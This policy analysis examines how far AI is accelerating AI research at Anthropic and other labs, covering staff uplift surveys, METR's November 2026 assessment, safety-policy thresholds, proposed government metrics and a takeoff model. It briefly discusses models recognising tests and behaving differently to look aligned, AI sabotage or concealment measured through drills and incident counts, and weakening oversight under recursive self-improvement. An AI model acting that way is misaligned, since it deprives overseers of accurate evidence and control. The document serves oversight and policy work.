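Measures of whole tasks avoid some of these problems. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20 percent of their work to Claude, mostly tedious tasks (Shibu 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development gave an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The company used its own models to rate the work.

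OpenAI's October figure of 46 percent is the rate at which agents complete research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent could complete nearly every task staff give it and still lead almost none of the company's research, if those tasks are small. It could also lead a quarter of the research and fail at much of it. Because they measure different things, Anthropic's 26 percent and OpenAI's 46 percent do not show which company has automated more.

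Each measure also doesn't fully account for how difficult the work is. The share of work led by AI depends on how the company weighs a thousand bug fixes against one decision about the next training run. The completion rate depends on which tasks people delegate. Todd has extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead most internal research by mid-2027 and that research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. AI probably takes on the easiest work first, so automating the rest could take longer than the extrapolation suggests.

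Results on fixed tests have also risen sharply. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. These are large gains in research engineering, but they do not make the company's training 52 times cheaper, because a test usually starts from code with far more room for improvement than the code engineers already use.

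### What staff say about uplift

The simplest way to measure uplift is to ask the people who use the tools, and the uplift they report has risen with each model. On the forum LessWrong, wunan discusses a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports a median of 4 for Mythos Preview in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees. The Indian Express gives an average of around 12 for the company's most capable internal model in October, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

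The groups and questions differed, so the rise from 2 to 12 can't be read as a trend. METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They came from informal polls on the company's Slack, and staff put little effort into answering. METR added that individual gains are not the same as a faster company.

People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the result. The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had increased their time by 19 percent. They thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when they were working at 0.84 times, an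 overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Those tools are now far out of date. If staff today made an error of the same size, a reported uplift of 12 would really be 8, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same.

Another problem is that faster work may not be more valuable. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart viewer in ten minutes that would have taken two hours by hand. The work is twelve times faster, but the researcher would never have built the viewer without AI. A survey published in May by METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately. The median reported gain was 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in value.

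In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed it. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a substantial speed-up well before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the case rested substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration, so outsiders could not have settled the matter by reading the report more closely.

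Critics outside the company doubted the fourfold figure too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the figure to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times faster at everything, including thinking and meetings, without AI. It considers this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, published just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. These are also judgements rather than measurements, but they come from people who aren't selling an AI product.

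### Why a large uplift can mean a small acceleration

Suppose AI can do half of a researcher's work, and the other half, waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, cannot go any faster. Even if AI does its half instantly, a week's work still takes half a week, so the researcher's output can at most double.

More generally, if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, output rises by

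1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster (s = 0.5, k = 12), output rises 1.85 times. A researcher who codes twelve times faster could honestly report an uplift of 12 while finishing fewer than twice as many projects. For total output to rise twelvefold, the work that AI cannot speed up would have to be less than a twelfth of the total. That is hard to reconcile with an index on which Claude led about a quarter of the research two months earlier, although AI can also speed up work that a person leads.

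A second loss occurs between researchers' output and the progress of the models. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so twice as many ideas will not produce twice as many discoveries if the number of chips stays the same. Models also improve partly through larger training runs, which do not depend on how fast researchers work. In the table, which uses made-up but plausible numbers, half of the original progress comes from better methods and half from more training compute, and better methods arrive in proportion to the square root of research labour.

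| Uplift across all research work | Speed-up in better methods | Overall acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Under these assumptions, an eightfold uplift nearly doubles the rate of progress. Staff reports of a twelvefold uplift could therefore be true even if the models improved only about twice as fast. But if better methods accounted for more of the progress, or extra labour helped more than the square root implies, a much smaller uplift would produce the same acceleration. Knowing the acceleration factor is therefore not enough to work out how much of the research AI has taken over.

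### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most direct evidence so far from outside a company. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything would prevent further acceleration.

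*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by thezvi, lists much of what Anthropic showed METR, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, several years of data on training efficiency, figures for headcount and computing power, the volume of code from some research teams, and spending on AI agents over time. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with important staff and worked closely with the two people it believed knew most about measuring acceleration at the company. The scope of the interviews was fixed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

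The main estimate, an acceleration factor of 1.9 since October 2025, is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not cover all the uncertainty. Thomas reports in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate moves further when METR makes other reasonable choices in the analysis.

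METR based its overall judgement on the interviews and internal data as well as the index. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate. A year of work would bring less than four months of extra progress at the low end of this range and two extra years at the high end, so a response plan that suits one case would hardly suit the other.

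The assessment still carries weight because its authors did not expect this result. According to thezvi, METR's team had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, to 1.7 times in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher still because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

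### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Determining what caused the acceleration is harder than measuring it. Infobae reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI added 0.72 and everything else added 0.18. Without the added help from AI, the rate would be 1.18, so on these figures AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

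This arithmetic resolves part of the apparent conflict between METR and Anthropic. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. An acceleration factor of nearly two is compatible with that, because Anthropic was comparing its research with and without AI, while METR was comparing this year with earlier ones. After reading both the public report and a private version, METR still judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

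METR reasons partly by elimination. Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, so a company whose progress doubles in speed must have sharply increased some input. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Training compute could still have grown a great deal over the year, but if it grew at the same rate before October 2025, it would have added about the same amount to progress in both periods. AI assistance is the obvious remaining candidate, and it fits what staff said in the interviews.

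Higher spending could still explain some of the acceleration of late 2025. Todd found that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI. A company with that much new money can hire strong researchers, buy training data and run many more experiments. METR's most confident finding does not rule out these explanations, because it concerns only training compute in the narrow sense. METR had data on headcount and on much of Anthropic's use of computing power, and presumably took them into account, but outsiders cannot see how. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration.

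One such cause could be reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models. These models brought a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mixes reasoning models with older models that improved more slowly. Some of the acceleration since then might only reflect the older models dropping out of the comparison. This would explain a higher rate than in 2024 but not a rate that kept rising through 2026.

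One weakness of the index is that it favours tasks a computer can easily check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messy work. METR also sees reasons to think that Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 was unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. On the other hand, a German version of METR's summary, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

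METR's interviews also suggest that Anthropic is still well short of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Staff said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. An acceleration factor for one year cannot show whether recursive self-improvement could sustain itself.

The most serious problem is that readers cannot properly check any of this. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could only state that redactions had occurred and which findings depended on them. Even with the unredacted evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

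Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report from Anthropic that would include its position under its own safety policy. His argument is a good reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a government agency with the clearance to keep them secret.

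### Fourteen things to measure

METR's assessment covered one company once. A government that wants to follow research automation needs metrics that several companies report regularly and in the same way. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 such metrics in March 2026. Some measure how much research AI does, and others measure whether people still understand and control it.

| Source of data | Metric | What it records |
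|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI research tests | Scores on work such as replicating papers and choosing ideas |
| Experiments | Team comparisons | Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks |
| Experiments | Sabotage drills | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's monitoring catches |
| Experiments | Misalignment tests | How readily models cheat, deceive or sabotage |
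| Experiments | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score |
| Surveys | Staff views | Reported use of AI and productivity gains, by type of task |
| Surveys | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in setting research priorities and approving training runs or releases |
| Operations | Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from tracking software |
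| Operations | Oversight reviews | Share of AI-produced work with defects, by how closely people checked it |
| Operations | Subversion incidents | Real cases of AI systems sabotaging research or hiding misbehaviour |
| Organisation | Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread in their performance |
| Organisation | Use of compute | How the company divides computing power among research activities |
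| Organisation | Capital share | Spending on compute as a percentage of all research spending |
| Organisation | Permission lists | What AI systems may do with and without human approval |

None of these measures is reliable alone. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing power and $1 billion on research staff, which gives a capital share of 75 percent. If its compute bill rises to $9 billion while the staff bill stays the same, the share rises to 90 percent. AI may have taken over work that the company would have hired people to do, or the company may have started a larger training run. Data on how the company uses its compute would help distinguish the two, because in the first case more of the chips would be running AI agents for its own researchers.

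Time records could show a change that code counts miss. If researchers stop writing code but spend those hours reviewing what AI wrote, their work has changed, but they may not be much faster. If review time also falls, the AI may have become more reliable, or people may have stopped checking its work. Defect rates from the oversight reviews would help show which. Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increased.

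They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, since AI agents leave detailed records and a company can monitor them in ways that people would not tolerate. It could also widen the gap, as Toner and colleagues feared, especially if researchers lose the hands-on practice they need to spot errors. For a state deciding on its posture, the gap matters as much as the speed of research. A company that doubles its pace and still understands its own models poses a smaller danger than a slower company that no longer does.

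The metrics that are easiest to report will come first. Headcount, compute use and capital share are relatively easy for a company to report. Oversight reviews take the most work, because the company has to tag AI's output and examine it again later. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, starting with high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute use and capital share. Industry totals protect commercial secrets, but they could hide a single company that was far ahead of the rest. For security purposes, a small group of officials would need the figures for each company.

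Outsiders can do some of this without companies' permission. Chan and colleagues think that public sources allow rough estimates of headcount and compute use. METR has looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that AI has sped up progress. Companies can't redact discoveries that others have already published, but they keep their own best methods secret, so public records are likely to miss the discoveries that matter most for AI research.

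### What happens once the numbers have consequences

At present, companies have reasons to make automation look impressive. Tom's Hardware notes that the figures on code and task success were self-reported and unaudited, and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. Chan and colleagues expect organisations to volunteer strong results on research tests and leave out weak ones, because strong results help with marketing and recruiting. If the same numbers could trigger emergency controls, the incentive would reverse. A company that had exaggerated its automation to investors might then understate it to the government, so officials could not correct for the bias they had seen in past reports.

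Most of the measures are easy to shift without changing any research:

- A company can lower its code share by crediting code to the engineer who approves it, whoever or whatever wrote it.
- It can lower the share of tasks that AI leads by having a person sign off at each stage and calling the AI an assistant. Its own models might do the rating, as at Anthropic.
- Survey results depend on whom the company asks and how it words the question. Staff who own shares, or who fear a shutdown, also have an interest in the answer.
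- The acceleration factor depends on which models and benchmarks go into the index.

The recent estimates for Anthropic show how easily the last of these could matter. The published factor rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added unreleased models. Nobody had cheated, but if the trigger had been 1.8, the decision would have depended on whether those models counted. A company near such a threshold could delay testing a new model, or leave it slightly unfinished, so that it had no score to report.

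The models could distort the results. Chan and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which can make them look better aligned than they are. If AI systems also rate how much research is automated, officials have to consider the accuracy of the raters as well as the honesty of the company.

Withholding evidence is simpler than manipulating it and harder to punish, since a company that never runs a survey has no embarrassing results to disclose. METR's access to Anthropic depended on an invitation, and Anthropic could refuse particular requests. Fewer companies would invite such an assessment if it could trigger restrictions. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, and the blogger thezvi supports the proposal. A subpoena would get around the redactions, but it works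 only for evidence the company has already collected. An ongoing requirement to keep certain records, with definitions fixed before anyone knows the results, would be more effective.

Auditors could compare figures that would be hard to falsify consistently. If a company reported that AI led only 5 percent of its research, but used most of its research compute to run AI agents, it would have to explain the discrepancy. Inspectors could also pick tasks at random from the agents' logs and check how the company had classified them. To hide extensive automation, staff would have to make matching changes to the logs, compute accounts and time records, and many people would know about it.

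None of this works across a border without the other side's consent. American officials could require such records from companies in the United States but not from Chinese developers, and Chinese officials could not require them from Anthropic or OpenAI. Each government would have to judge the other's progress from released models, chip purchases, published research and intelligence. Those sources are better for estimating how much computing power a rival has than for determining whether people or AI systems are directing it.

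## Has a company's own threshold for automated research been met?

AI companies' safety policies contain the nearest thing to a working trigger for automated research. Each policy names capabilities that call for stronger precautions. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. This followed months of disagreement over whether the evidence was strong enough, which stemmed partly from how the threshold was defined.

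### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. Anthropic currently evaluates its models only on AI research, where they are probably strongest and where faster progress could bring on all the other risks the policy covers.

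A company can meet this threshold in two ways. The replacement route requires models that could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The acceleration route is about the pace of progress, and it has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
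- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

An acceleration factor of 2 means progress at double the rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. A company whose yearly gain rose from ninefold to 18-fold would have an acceleration factor of only about 1.3.

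The baseline can be interpreted in more than one way. If the rate in the comparison period METR used for Anthropic is set at 1, METR's central estimate for October 2026 is 1.9. Anthropic has to reach 2 if the baseline is that earlier rate. The required rate is higher if the baseline is the rate Anthropic would have today without AI's added help, because METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and the rest to other causes. If AI still caused 80 percent of the acceleration, the required rate would be 2.67, twice the rate of 1.33 that Anthropic would have without that help.

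The lower figure fits the text better, because under the stricter interpretation AI would account for the whole doubling by definition, and a separate condition about the cause would be unnecessary. But both figures are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the same evidence could support either answer.

Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but models improve no faster than before because discoveries have become harder to find. Anthropic's reason was that the pace of improvement might stay the same. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

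That exclusion makes sense for a company worried about an intelligence explosion. A government would still want to know about the excluded case, because AI would be doing much of the research, with the oversight problems that brings, and progress could speed up sharply if the bottleneck were removed.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI warned of a model that improves itself and so becomes able to make further improvements. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the framework's concern that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

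Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The lower "High" level corresponds to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

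Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also had separate levels for accelerating AI research and for automating it. The first applied when AI use had made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The second applied when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

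By those definitions, a company that doubled its pace would satisfy the main condition of Anthropic's acceleration route and perhaps reach Google DeepMind's speed level. It would fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a sustained pace at which progress that used to take a year takes about ten weeks. A government that waited for any company to report meeting its own threshold would be using several different triggers, and the company with the strictest definition would be the last to report.

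### From very low risk to a factor of 1.97

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR agreed with that rating for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, even though it found the report's evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing survey answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

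Later models did not at first change Anthropic's position. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not meet the threshold by either route. On 1 September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

Between those two releases, on 14 August, Anthropic published its second risk report, covering the period up to 15 July. The company now rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document, found that it held this rating with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that they no longer registered improvements in the models. Assessing the replacement route depends heavily on such tests, so the company had lost much of its ability to tell how close its models were to meeting the threshold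 by that route.

On the acceleration route, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI produced the 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster trends going.

METR reviewed this part of the August report with access to the unredacted version and published its review on 5 November. It calculated that the figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Zinner also reports that METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

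Anthropic's description of the figure, 1.97, as "less than a factor of 2" was accurate. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about 11 days of baseline progress over a year, far less than the uncertainty in METR's later estimate. Measurements that imprecise can't establish whether a company is just below 2 or just above it. A reader of the public report who took "less than a factor of 2" to mean something like 1.4 would have thought the company was much further from the threshold than 1.97 implies.

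By October, at least one person at METR, Ajeya Cotra, thought that the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed", as quoted by thezvi. She had read both METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, but she was giving her own interpretation, and she had more recent evidence than the August report contained.

### Three filings in 16 days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe the risks of its business to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales in the US. On 26 October, it warned in its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the latter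 statement concerned future models. Anthropic stressed at that point that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that the amendment also removed the sentence saying Anthropic had not designated any current model.

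Anthropic's system card (the safety documentation) for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

Both statements can be true, because the acceleration route depends on a trend across models and Anthropic can count expected progress. Suppose a company's capability index rose ten points a year before AI contributed much, so the threshold is 20 points a year. Its finished models, including the newest, show a rise of 18 points a year, but its staff forecast 23 based on results from models still in training. If the other conditions hold, the company has met the threshold even though none of its finished models shows the required rate.

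Counting expected progress lets a company take precautions earlier. The research behind a model is over by the time its scores show up in a trend, and Anthropic wrote that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A company that waits for several finished models to confirm a doubling would start taking precautions after the research had sped up. For the same reason, a forecast is more useful than a confirmed measurement to a government that needs a long time to respond.

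The policy sets no deadline for the expected doubling. Under a literal reading, a company meets this condition whether it expects its pace to double next quarter or in five years. Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from sharing forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic made the determination because it had strong evidence of an imminent doubling or because it was being cautious with weak evidence.

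The determination may reflect legal caution. Investors can sue over undisclosed risks, so lawyers have good reason to mention anything that might later go wrong when they draft a prospectus. Saying that its models are about to build their successors much faster could also help the company attract buyers. Neither motive makes the determination false, and METR's findings from the week before independently support it. But the filing alone would be weak evidence that the pace of progress had doubled.

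### What meeting the threshold changes

Under its policy, Anthropic plans several measures for this level of capability. It plans unusually ambitious security research to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles. Other plans include systematic tests of its models' alignment and an internal team that is better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Its risk reports, which at least one outside reviewer is to review, are to cover progress on all these measures.

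Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes these as steps Anthropic plans to have taken by the time it reaches the threshold. A determination based on expected progress could leave the company some time to finish them. But Anthropic treats the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. It says developers should show that no insider, including the chief executive, and not even a top-tier state could misuse or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. It also says they should consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence about those systems' safety. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone, arguing that if a careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

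The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model that capable can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably when a pause would matter most for national security. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this is not a commitment that a government can plan around.

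The company's statements to investors support the same conclusion. After a close reading of the October prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. The founders were somewhat more open to restraint in their letter to investors. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, they acknowledged that developing AI safely might require slowing its progress, especially when AI systems were driving that progress.

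A determination based on expected progress also makes it unclear whether some of the policy's procedures apply. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important evidence. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company met the threshold but that its newest released model did not. Read literally, the policy may not require a review, since no model has been found highly capable. But Anthropic also writes that it intends the term "highly capable" to match the threshold, which suggests that the requirement does apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can request an outside review in either case.

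The deadlines have a similar gap. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. A forecast about future models does not trigger this deadline. Otherwise, Anthropic must issue a risk report every three to six months, so the report after August's was due by mid-February 2027.

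After the determination, Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. UA.News relays that Anthropic was considering a change to the policy that would preserve human control over the development of frontier models. It did not expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new generations without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes this to the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

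In a statement published by ETV Bharat on 5 November, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" and said it would describe new safety and security measures. The report would answer most of the open questions, but it is unclear whether it had appeared by early December.

### What a government would have to do differently

A company can change its own threshold at any time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee giving personal views expected the February rewrite to upset people who saw the policy as hard commitments, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi predicts that if a model meets a company's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. Anthropic's November determination is some evidence against that prediction, since the definition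 was loose enough for the company to keep saying the threshold had not been met.

An official version would need to settle in advance what Anthropic's policy leaves to judgement. It would have to name the capability index, the baseline period and the models that count, including unreleased ones, and set a time limit on forecasts, such as a better-than-even chance of a doubling within six months. Because no estimate is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, the response should begin below 2 and grow in steps. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding precautions.

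Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether the threshold has been met. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, have the final say on risk assessments. The board and the trust must also approve only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other companies' risks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued in an essay of early December that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also called for independent audits of risk assessments and for evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

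Outside review is also slow. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, the public learned of that possibility from METR 113 days later. Anthropic made its own determination 118 days after 15 July. At double the baseline rate, AI would have made almost eight months of ordinary progress in those 118 days.

Anthropic made its determination public in a document for prospective investors, nine days before its shares were due to start trading. Governments should not rely on a share sale happening to prompt disclosure, because a private company that is not raising money from the public has no such document to amend, and neither does a laboratory run by a foreign government. A better rule would require developers to notify a designated agency within days of making such a determination and to hand over the forecasts behind it.

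A threshold could be based on how a company has arranged its people and AI systems instead of on the pace of progress. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation with an initiative on the subject, asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A rule based on configuration could apply, for instance, once AI systems can choose experiments and start training runs without a person's approval.

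Anthropic's policy already requires the company to include in its risk reports any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, regardless of how much the model accelerates research. An inspector could check compliance using access permissions and logs, and would not need to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. A company could evade such a rule by having an employee approve every step without looking, so the inspector would also need to check how long employees spend on each approval and how often they refuse.

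## How fast could progress become once AI does the research?

When AI systems do AI research, a better system is like a larger and more skilled research workforce, which can then build even better systems. But discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up or dies away depends on which effect is stronger. Most forecasts of takeoff compare the two using a version of a model that economists developed to study innovation.

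### The feedback model

The model covers only software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods on a fixed stock of chips. A fast takeoff would probably begin in software, because new chip factories take years to build, while a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once. The model also assumes that AI systems already do all of the research.

Let A be software capability and I be the total research input so far. The most important quantity is r, the number of times A doubles each time I doubles, so that A is proportional to I^r. Doubling the total research input makes software four times as capable if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as capable if r is 0.5.

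The feedback comes from a second assumption, that the amount of research done each month is proportional to A. For instance, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers.

Now compare one doubling of A with the next. For A to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The workforce doing that research is twice as large. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

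2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table gives the results for four values of r, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure for the current effect of software improvements on training efficiency.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
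|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | 15 months | 65 months | 20 years |
| 1 | Same length | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 2.8 months | 1.6 months | 2 years 4 months |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 5 weeks | 6 days | 1 year 3 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as capable in the model's terms. They take two decades if r is 0.7 and less than two and a half years if r is 1.2, so a modest error in estimating r can change the forecast from a slow takeoff to a fast one.

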